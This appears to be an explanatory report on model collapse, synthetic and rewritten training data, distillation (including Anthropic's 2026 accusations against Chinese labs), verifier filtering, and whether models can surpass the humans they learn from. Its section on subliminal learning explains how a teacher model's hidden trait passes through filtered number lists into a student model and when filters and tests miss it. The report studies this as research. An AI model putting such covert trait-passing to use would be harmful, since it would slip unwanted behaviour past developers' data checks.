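Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, argue that researchers have used the term for different phenomena. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already counted at least four, including error that grows without limit, outputs that shrink to one or a few types, outputs that become uniform, and the amplification of an earlier model's quirks. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also notes that the field has no general definition.

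Whether a sequence of models counts as collapsing can depend on the definition of collapse. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) say that collapse occurs if the ratio of a model's error to that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data grows without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulating sequence keeps its error below a fixed bound, so it could count as safe if collapse means unbounded error. It could still count as collapsing under Wu, Zhou and Su's definition, because after ten rounds its error is about 15 times that of a model trained on an equally large set of human data, and the ratio keeps rising.

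Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often leave out how long collapse takes. They consider a model that only copies the frequencies in its training sample. The expected number of training rounds before only one outcome is left grows in proportion to the sample size. With a billion documents per round and one new model a year, reaching that point would take on the order of a billion years. If this simple picture is right, they say, total collapse poses "virtually no present threat".

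That is reassuring about total collapse but less so about rare knowledge, which can vanish in the first round. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that people may care more about how fast rare cases disappear. For a successor meant to surpass experts, these cases may be the most valuable data, because expert knowledge is often written down in only a few places.

### When models learn from one another

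Most of this work is about a single model that learns from its own output. But the web contains text from many models, and newer research examines what happens when they learn from each other.

Wu and colleagues represent training as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. A source is stable if it never changes, as with human data or an old model that its developer no longer updates. A model is unstable if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source. They prove that unstable models collapse, along with every model that learns from one of them, directly or through other models. All other models avoid collapse, even if they train only on synthetic data.

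In one of their examples, three models learn only from each other, and a fourth learns from human data and from one of the three. The fourth model collapses too, even if nearly all its data is human. The three models' errors grow without limit, and the fourth picks up a fixed share of one model's error, so its own error also grows without limit. In a second example, a fixed model teaches several others, and none of them collapses. If the teacher starts to learn from one of its students, it is no longer a stable source, and it collapses along with all its students.

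These statements are about infinitely many rounds, and the early effects can be small. If a model gets 10% of its data from an unstable source, it inherits about 1% of that source's squared error. The proof also requires every source to keep supplying at least a minimum share of the data, but a developer that notices a bad source can drop it. A laboratory that includes old human text in each training run also always has a stable source. The result is more useful for showing developers what to avoid than for predicting what is likely to happen.

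Vu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind and found both a benefit and a drawback. They gave science questions to one copy of a small language model and school mathematics problems to another, and they gave both copies the same collection of books. In each round, each model generated text from prompts in its own subject, and this text went into a common pool for the next round of training. The table shows the average next-token penalty for Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters before and after 15 rounds.

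| Model and test | No generated data | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.2 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 1.2 → 1.9 |
| Science model on maths | 2.0 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Maths model on science | 3.7 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

When trained on an equal mix of original and generated data, each model kept nearly all its skill in its own subject and improved at the other's. The science model was never trained on the human-written mathematics problems, but it learned from the mathematics model's output. Synthetic text can therefore carry human knowledge to a developer that lacks it, although this transfer adds nothing to the models' combined knowledge.

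The models also became more alike. With the equal mix, the similarity of their answers to science prompts rose from 0.73 to 0.88, and that of their continuations of the shared books from 0.50 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical. If all developers' models converge like this, each can learn less from the others. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* argues for keeping them different. Vu and colleagues used small pretrained models and assumed that all new text was synthetic, so their numbers are unlikely to apply to the real web.

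Other theoretical work from 2026 refines these conditions but does not overturn them. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, and adds some fresh real data in every round. The models still drift away from the real data, and cutting the noise process off early, an unavoidable shortcut, is enough to cause this. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines whether generated data can make a statistical procedure discard important variables before it fits the final model. It cites earlier findings that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the sample size changes over time. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that a sufficiently high share of real data is critical for stability.

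### Machine-written text on the web

Vu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues that found that up to 40% of content on popular sites such as Quora was AI-generated. This is an upper figure for sites where people post answers, which are easy to produce with a chatbot, so it doesn't represent the whole web. It is also a poor guide to how much of a training set is AI-generated, because developers select only a small part of what they collect and add older text.

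Wu and colleagues point to evidence that synthetic material has also entered the datasets researchers use to test models and the annotations crowdworkers are paid to produce. The annotations may be the more serious problem for human data, because developers rely on annotators for judgements that a model can't already supply. When an annotator pastes in a chatbot's answer, the developer pays for model output instead of human judgement.

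Developers can't just remove model-written text, because they often can't recognise it. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect contamination, notes that earlier studies of collapse give no method for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text is affected. Shumailov and colleagues expect this to favour companies that collected web text before chatbots became popular, because nobody can now recreate those collections. They also expect records of genuine human interactions with models to become more valuable. Chat logs have an advantage because the developer knows which words its own model produced, though not whether the user pasted in text from another model.

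There seems to be no public measurement showing that machine-written text on the web has harmed a recent large model. The clear cases of model collapse come from small models in experiments that researchers designed to produce it. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that progress on many benchmarks has accelerated in recent years. Machine-written text was spreading over the same period, so any harm so far has evidently been too small to outweigh the improvements from computing power and better training methods. It could still be slowing progress, or causing models to lose rare knowledge that benchmarks seldom test.

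A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether their web text dates from before or after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the newer pages also cover newer events and may differ in other ways. The best questions for detecting damage would be about facts that appear on only a few pages, since the theory predicts that models lose those first.

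## When does model-written data make a better model?

Model-written data can improve a model when it adds information the model didn't already have. In the simplest accounts of model collapse, the data is sampled at random from an earlier model and adds nothing, but developers who use synthetic data on purpose usually do more than that. They may have a model rewrite human text so that it is easier to learn from, using information from the people who wrote the original. They may train on the answers of a stronger model, which supplies the information. Or they may generate many answers and keep only those that pass a check, which adds information about which answers are right.

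### Rewriting what people wrote

A faithful rewrite of a page may help a model learn more, even though it adds no facts. A model often doesn't absorb the facts on a page in one pass, and the rewrite repeats them in different words.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Starting with unfiltered web pages, the researchers used Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, to produce three kinds of text: web pages rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like English, web pages turned into questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web. They mixed each kind with raw web text in several proportions and measured how well the trained models predicted other human writing.

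| Training text | Result compared with raw web text alone |
|---|---|
| One-third rewritten, two-thirds web | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, at larger data budgets |
| Two-thirds rewritten, one-third web | Similar to the one-third mixture |
| Rewritten only | No faster |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Worse |
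| Textbooks only | Much worse |

A finer search over about 400 more models put the best share of rewritten text at around 30%.

If that speed-up equals having 5 to 10 times as much data, it would cut the data term in the refitted Chinchilla formula by 44% to 57%. On the earlier estimate, adding a year of filtered ChatGPT messages to a large training set would cut that term by less than 10%. But the longest runs used 200 billion tokens, and today's largest disclosed training sets are more than 100 times that size, so the whole gain may not carry over.

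The difference between rewritten text and generated textbooks suggests that the human source matters. A rewritten page keeps its author's knowledge, while a generated textbook depends on what the model learned in training. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rewritten text, but the textbook results partly resembled the predictions of collapse theory.

Kang and colleagues also estimate that nearly all the mixtures have a lower error floor than raw web text. This seems to contradict Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that even a small synthetic share can leave an error that more data won't remove. But Dohmatob and colleagues treat the human data as the correct standard, and unfiltered web pages are a poor standard for the cleaner text on which Kang and colleagues tested their models. Similarity to the test text can't be the whole explanation, because the raw web text was closer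 to it in individual word counts than the synthetic data was.

Researchers compared Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters to see whether a better rewriter would help. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than the smallest. The largest did no better than the 8-billion-parameter model with questions and answers, and did worse with Wikipedia-style text. If the benefit came mainly from the rewriter's own knowledge, the largest model should have produced the best training text.

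In all these experiments, however, the rewriter was larger than the models trained on its text, so the results don't show that a model can prepare better data for a successor larger than itself. The advantage of synthetic text also seemed smaller for larger models. The comparison was with unfiltered pages, so some of the gain may come from cleanup that developers already do by filtering.

*Kimi K2* (Moonshot's Kimi Team, 2025) reports a smaller test on a much larger model. The team further trained an early version of Kimi K2 on wiki text in three ways and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

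| Training text | Passes over the text | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewritten versions | 1 each | 28.94% |

About 70% of the improvement came from a single rewrite, even though the model read the same words ten times. Varying the rewrites added only the last 1.6 points. The rest may come from clearer wording or from facts the rewriter added. The team checked that each rewrite kept its source's meaning, which makes added facts less likely but doesn't rule them out.

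The team rewrote each of the other large collections of factual text at most twice. It also turned mathematical documents into study notes and translated some from other languages into English. Translation, for example, can help by giving an English-speaking model access to material that people had written only in Chinese or Russian. The team still regards synthetic data as an open research problem, partly because rewriting can introduce errors.

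Rewriting can therefore make a limited supply of human text go further, perhaps several times further, but it is unlikely to give a successor much that people hadn't already written down.

### Learning from a stronger model

To distil a model, a developer sends it prompts, collects its answers and trains another model to reproduce them. The model that answers is the teacher and the one that learns is the student. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ the student's probability for the same answer. The student's average penalty is

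$$-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log p_\theta(y\mid x) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

$H(q)$ depends only on how varied the teacher's answers are, so training the student can't change it. The other term measures the mismatch between the two models and reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly, so the best possible student under this objective is a copy of the teacher. If the teacher gets 80% of a set of problems right, a perfect copy also gets 80% right and makes the same kinds of mistakes.

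Distillation helps weaker models catch up more readily than it improves the best models, because the best model has no stronger teacher to copy. A weak student can learn a lot from a strong teacher, and its developer doesn't have to rediscover how to solve the problems. That is probably why imitating GPT-4o-mini helped Mistral so much in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

A student can still surpass its teacher with help from another source. The developer might combine teachers with different strengths, as Vu and colleagues did with their science and mathematics models. The developer might also give the teacher far more computing time per answer than the student will have, which is the idea behind the loop that Genewein and colleagues describe. Or the developer might discard the teacher's worst answers, if there is some way to recognise them.

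### The dispute over copying Claude

Distillation became a political issue in 2026, after Anthropic accused Chinese companies of secretly copying its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's skills in reasoning, programming and using software tools.

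Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account records and, in some cases, information from other firms. It accuses them of hiding what they were doing and breaking its terms of service. It calls distillation itself legitimate and common, and AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed distillation as one of seven kinds of misuse. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) says that Anthropic now accuses at least seven Chinese laboratories, and gives these totals for four of them.

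| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June and July |

These numbers are large for a set of training examples but small compared with a pretraining set. If we assume an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 36 trillion used to train its Qwen3 models. Such data would be valuable for the quality of the answers rather than the amount of text.

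Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed Claude's replies to those customers, who thought they were using Kimi. If this is true, it matters for the data flywheel because Moonshot could have collected real people's problems together with a stronger model's solutions. Ordinary chat logs pair those problems only with attempts by the developer's own model.

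The accused companies have said little in public. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies named in February had responded before it published. Anthropic separately accused Alibaba in June. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to the newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

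On 8 September, the FBI and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically copying American models. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the claims were groundless and that distillation was a neutral technique used around the world, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry's reply came two days before Exame published its article on Anthropic's new figures.

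Outsiders can't easily tell how much the copying helped. The clearest example is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. K3 sometimes called itself Claude. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

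Successful distillation would produce these results, but they don't prove that it happened. A model could learn to call itself Claude from conversations posted online, and any strong model that falls short of the leader will show the same pattern of scores. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers thought the claim lacked evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

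A company that relies on distillation benefits quickly when a rival improves its model, but it has to wait for the rival to do so. In February, Anthropic reported that it had released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

DeepSeek allegedly also used Claude to grade answers. This is a different way to learn from a stronger model, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher only judges them. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a student trained this way might eventually write better answers than its teacher.

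### Keeping only what passes a check

Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers and 300 of them are right. A verifier passes 95% of the right answers, which is 285. If it also passes 5% of the 700 wrong ones, another 35 get through, and 89% of the kept answers are right. If it passes 20% of the wrong ones, 140 get through, and only 67% of the kept answers are right. In both cases, filtering raises the share of right answers well above the original 30% without the verifier writing or correcting any answers.

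The general rule is easiest to see in odds. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $\phi$ the share of right answers that pass and $\psi$ the share of wrong answers that pass. Then

$$\frac{\text{right answers kept}}{\text{wrong answers kept}} = \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\phi}{\psi}.$$

The stricter verifier multiplies the odds of a right answer by 19, and the more lenient one by 4.75. The quality of the resulting data depends heavily on how hard the problems were.

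| Right before checking | Right after checking, if 5% of wrong answers pass | Right after checking, if 20% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 83% |
| 30% | 89% | 67% |
| 10% | 68% | 35% |
| 1% | 16% | 5% |

At a success rate of 1%, even the stricter verifier accepts about five wrong answers for every right one. For 89% of the accepted answers to be correct again, it could accept only about one in every 850 wrong answers. The problems a model almost never solves are also the ones that could extend its abilities most, so the verifier has to be most accurate on those problems.

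Filtering also favours easy problems. If a model solves half its problems 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, about 98% of the right answers kept will be for the easier half. A developer who doesn't correct for this will mostly train the next model on what the last one could already do.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, propose verification as the remedy for collapse. In their mathematical model, a generator labels examples as belonging to one of two classes, a verifier removes some of them, and a new model learns from the rest. With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

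$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

Above that point, the successor learns to give the wrong answer every time. The threshold is the error rate at which right and wrong labels are equally common in the kept data, as rearranging the formula shows. Without a verifier it is 50%, so a generator that is wrong 70% of the time would produce a successor that is always wrong. The two verifiers in the example raise the threshold to 95% and 83%, so either would prevent this.

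The theory overstates how well imperfect verifiers usually work. With only two classes and unlimited data, correct labels outweigh wrong ones as long as they are the majority. But a language model can be wrong in many ways, and a verifier may repeatedly accept the same convincing mistake, in which case more data would reinforce it.

Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on a small model that they had trained to calculate eigenvalues, a standard problem in linear algebra. The model produced 50 candidate answers for each problem, and often one was accurate but wasn't the one it rated most probable. Its top-rated answer was within 1% of the true answer 19.2% of the time, while at least one of the 50 was that close in 60.4% of cases. With a stricter limit of 0.5%, the figures were 2.4% and 22.9%.

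The higher figures come from a perfect selector with access to the true answers, so they are an upper limit. Experiments with imperfect selectors were still encouraging. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries and trained new models on them. The new models could outperform the one that wrote the summaries when an imperfect selector chose which summaries to train on, but without selection they were worse, even with more data.

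A stronger model isn't always a better verifier. Llama 3, though newer and more capable, did worse at selecting Llama 2's summaries than Llama 2 did. But having a model judge its own answers doesn't always work either, as the eigenvalue model was no use at this. Developers therefore have to measure how well a verifier works on each task rather than infer it from the verifier's general ability.

In these experiments, only the answers were synthetic. The matrices and news articles came from outside the model being tested. To build a successor this way, a developer also needs a supply of useful problems, from people or from another model. The Kimi Team tried to solve this for software tools, where good human demonstrations are rare, by generating the tools, tasks and demonstrations together and checking the results. Reinforcement learning can also use a verifier to check results, but does so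 repeatedly as the model learns.

Checking a model's answers offers a clearer route past the best existing model than rewriting or plain distillation does. It requires a model that sometimes succeeds and a reliable way to verify its successes, but no stronger teacher. A verifier may already exist for a mathematical proof, whereas it may take years to find out whether a business strategy or a new theory of consciousness was any good, and we may never find out.

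### What a filter can miss

A filter can work as intended and still let something unwanted through. Cloud and colleagues found an example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it becomes more likely to choose a cat when asked for its favourite animal.

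The filter fails because no individual number is suspicious. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes how often it outputs certain numbers, and the student picks up this pattern from thousands of lists. One hypothesis is that some tokens are entangled inside a model, so that making a certain number more likely also makes "cat" more likely. If so, the effect should be strongest when teacher and student share a base model, because the same tokens would be entangled in both.

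Other researchers found that the effect disappeared when training skipped the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions. This suggests a better filter, but it would also remove the tokens from which the student has the most to learn in ordinary distillation.

Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it, but disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. The effect also depended heavily on the size of the addition, known as its rank. In one test, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32, but in only 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512.

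The effect also depended on using similar opening instructions in training and testing. When both instructions named the model as ChatGPT, wolves appeared in up to 97.9% of answers. When the researchers tested the same student with Qwen's usual instruction, the figure was 0.9%, so a developer who tested it only that way would have missed the problem.

This makes subliminal learning an unlikely way for traits to spread reliably through full-scale training, at least in the form studied so far. The original experiments also found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies. More generally, filtering out incorrect examples doesn't ensure that a student will learn only what the remaining examples appear to teach, so developers also have to test the student itself, under more than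 one set of instructions.

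## Can a model trained on human data surpass the people who produced it?

A model can surpass every individual it learned from, as researchers have shown with chess models trained only on weak players' games. It is less clear whether a model can surpass what people know collectively. The mathematical results that AI companies announced in 2026 suggest that it can in at least one field, but those models probably trained on more than human data, and mathematicians have yet to check many of the results.

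### The argument for a ceiling

The limit on plain distillation seems to apply to pretraining on human text too. A model that imitated people perfectly would perform as they do and make the same mistakes.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. Suppose $k$ experts answer the same questions equally often, and a model learns to reproduce their answers perfectly. It then gives each answer as often as the experts do on average, so its score $R$ is the average of theirs:

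$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_k}{k} \le \max_i R_i.$$

If three experts get 50%, 60% and 70% of the questions right, the model gets 60%. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a model that can learn anything.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replies that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. The person who wrote the page only had to multiply the primes, but a model sees the product first and has to factorise it to predict them, which is much harder. If the first prime has 20 digits, a model that can't factorise has to spread its probability over about two quintillion candidates, for a total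 penalty of about 42. A model that can factorise has almost no penalty.

Ordinary text contains similar problems. Scientists write the results section of a paper by reporting what happened, but a model could predict that section reliably only if it could predict how the experiment would turn out. Human error can also be hard to predict, and someone who can tell exactly which mistake a person is about to make understands something that person doesn't. A model can likewise imitate people's mistakes without sharing the misunderstandings behind them.

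Yudkowsky is right that pretraining still rewards improvement beyond the human level, but rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that a model will acquire it. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic saw no reason to think that existing designs could ever predict that well with a realistic model size and amount of data. Learning to factorise would also hardly change a model's average penalty, because lists of primes are so rare in the training data.

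The same critic pointed out that a model trained purely to predict would use any superhuman ability only for prediction. Where a typical writer would make a mistake, the model will reproduce it, even if it can work out the right answer. To get the right answer, the developer has to change how the model selects its outputs or train it further.

Another commenter summarised AI researcher Yann LeCun's objection that good next-token prediction doesn't guarantee a good long answer, because each mistake becomes part of the text that the model continues. If a model wrongly writes that a queen has been captured in a chess game, it will analyse the rest of the game without that queen. Models have since produced long proofs, which suggests that developers can at least control this problem.

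We can infer little about a model's limits from the label "next-token predictor". Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are predictors in the same sense, since our brains predict what we will sense next. Being predictors doesn't stop people from inventing things.

### Averaging out mistakes

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform all the people who produced its training data. It can average out their individual errors, rely on whoever knows each subject best, or combine knowledge that no one person has in full.

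Averaging can be surprisingly powerful. Suppose 101 people judge whether a statement is true, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that a majority is right is

$$\sum_{j=51}^{101}\binom{101}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,101-j} \approx 0.98.$$

This works only to the extent that people make different mistakes. Suppose every judge gets the same fifth of the statements wrong and is right 75% of the time about the rest. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding more judges wouldn't improve that. A vote can also be less accurate than a single judge. If a common misconception leads each judge to the wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time.

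A language model can hold something like a vote through its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its more probable outputs. If the model has learned a probability $p(y)$ for each answer $y$, then at temperature $\tau$ it uses

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the model imitates its sources. Suppose 40% of them give the right answer and 30% give each of two wrong ones. The model is right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 90% at 0.1, and almost always at 0.001. The proof of the ceiling doesn't apply below a temperature of 1, because the model no longer gives each answer as often as people do.

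Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on written records of games from Lichess, a free chess server. The models learned to predict the next character in each record, without seeing a board or being told the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three different strengths.

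The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. They surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was over five percentage points. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment. Since different players blunder in different ways, a vote removes many of these errors.

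Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data lacked variety. Random mistakes may explain the gap between a 1000-rated player and a 1500-rated one, but not the gap between 1500 and 2000. The moves in the 1500 dataset were indeed less varied than those in the other two, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that came up often, so they had little data on the middle of the game. If their explanation is right, averaging helps least when the sources are already good, because they share most of their remaining errors.

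Even the improved models were far from superhuman. The researchers estimate that the one trained on the weakest players would lose more games than it won against Stockfish's level 1. They also say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

In a later experiment, Abreu and colleagues showed that averaging can work even when the sources are usually wrong. They created simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places, and trained GPT-2, a small older language model, on their writing. Each expert got only 20% of the facts right, but a model trained on 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, while the others gave many different wrong ones. Real errors are seldom so scattered. People who don't know the capital of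 Australia often say Sydney, and if enough of them do, the most common answer will be wrong.

Averaging also hinders discovery, because a low temperature suppresses unusual answers whether they are right or wrong. If one physicist has a correct new idea and a hundred others reject it, the model will give the majority's answer.

### Finding the right expert and combining what experts know

A model doesn't need a vote if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 10% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each is right half the time. If each of them writes 80% of the text about their own subject, a model that simply imitates the text will be right

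$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 74\%$$

of the time, even at a temperature of 1. The ceiling proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that both experts answer every question equally often.

Abreu and colleagues give a condition for a model to surpass two experts, $a$ and $b$, in this way:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\right] > 0.$$

Here $r$ is an expert's expected score on a question, and $g$ is the probability that the text about it comes from that expert. The better expert has to write more of the text. In the example, the product is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ for both subjects. If the two experts mostly wrote about each other's subjects instead, the product would be negative, and the model would be right only 26% of the time.

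They also tested this with simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model still became highly accurate when there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects. This may be why a chatbot can discuss both international law and Dostoevsky better than most people can discuss either. But relying on the right expert for each subject gives a model broader knowledge than any one person has, without making it better than the best specialist in any subject.

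A model could also surpass the people who produced its data by combining what they know. Suppose one person knows which town an engineer was born in, and another knows which river runs through that town. Neither can say which river runs through the engineer's birthplace, but a model that has learned both facts might. Abreu and colleagues studied two-step questions like this, where no single expert knew both facts. They argue that a model may learn to connect facts because doing so is simpler than memorising the answer for every combination.

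The simulated experts in this test never wrote anything false. Real text contains errors, and they compound when an answer depends on a chain of facts. If each step is right 90% of the time, a two-step answer is right 81% of the time and a ten-step answer 35%.

Combining facts still leaves more room for discovery than averaging or finding the right expert, because it may produce an answer that nobody has written down. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, and people can have considered only a tiny fraction of them. But nearly all the pairs are useless, so the developer again needs a verifier to find the valuable ones.

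### Can a model form new concepts?

Genewein and colleagues describe a possible limit they call the "abstraction barrier". One of them, Alexander Lerchner, hypothesizes that AI systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine existing human concepts but may be unable to form new ones.

Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

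That is probably true, but no one alive in 1650 could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries of new observations and experiments. The thought experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model would lack the ability to form concepts or only the evidence that led people to them.

Lerchner also argues on philosophical grounds that computation alone can't discover a basic new concept, because this requires an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality. If "experiencing" means having conscious sensations, the argument depends on a highly contested view of the mind. If it means only observing the world and acting on it, an AI system with sensors and a laboratory might qualify. Genewein and colleagues suggest interactive learning as a possible remedy, which fits the second reading better.

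Genewein and colleagues also think that a large group of AI systems might become superintelligent even if no single one gets past the barrier. Such a group could divide up the work. But if its members are copies of one model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them would be much less useful than one among independent judges. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much identical models can gain from working together.

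Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a more concrete test. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports that he would train an AI system on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said in February 2026 that existing systems didn't generate new scientific hypotheses of this calibre. 程's October article *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026) describes a harder version, in which the cutoff is 1901 and the system has to produce Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity.

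The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes Hassabis as saying that a system that passed the Einstein test would be AGI. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that it would be superintelligence, because Einstein was so exceptional. Musk seems right that the test is too demanding for AGI, at least if AGI means matching a typical person. But a system that only matched Einstein would still fall well short of DeepMind's standard for ASI.

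The test would also be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for pretraining, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from. If it succeeded, the developers would have to show that the data contained no later physics and that nobody who knew the answer had guided the system.

### The new mathematics of 2026

If a model solves a problem that no mathematician has solved, it can't have found the solution by voting among human answers or copying the best expert. New mathematics is therefore some of the best evidence against the imitation ceiling, provided the problem really was unsolved and the proof is correct.

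Neither is easy to establish. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found solutions that people had already published, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the site's owner didn't know of a solution.

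By January 2026, the same list credited AI systems with a role in several genuine changes from "open" to "solved", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems*. The systems made progress by themselves in some cases and helped find earlier work in others. In February, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems set by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

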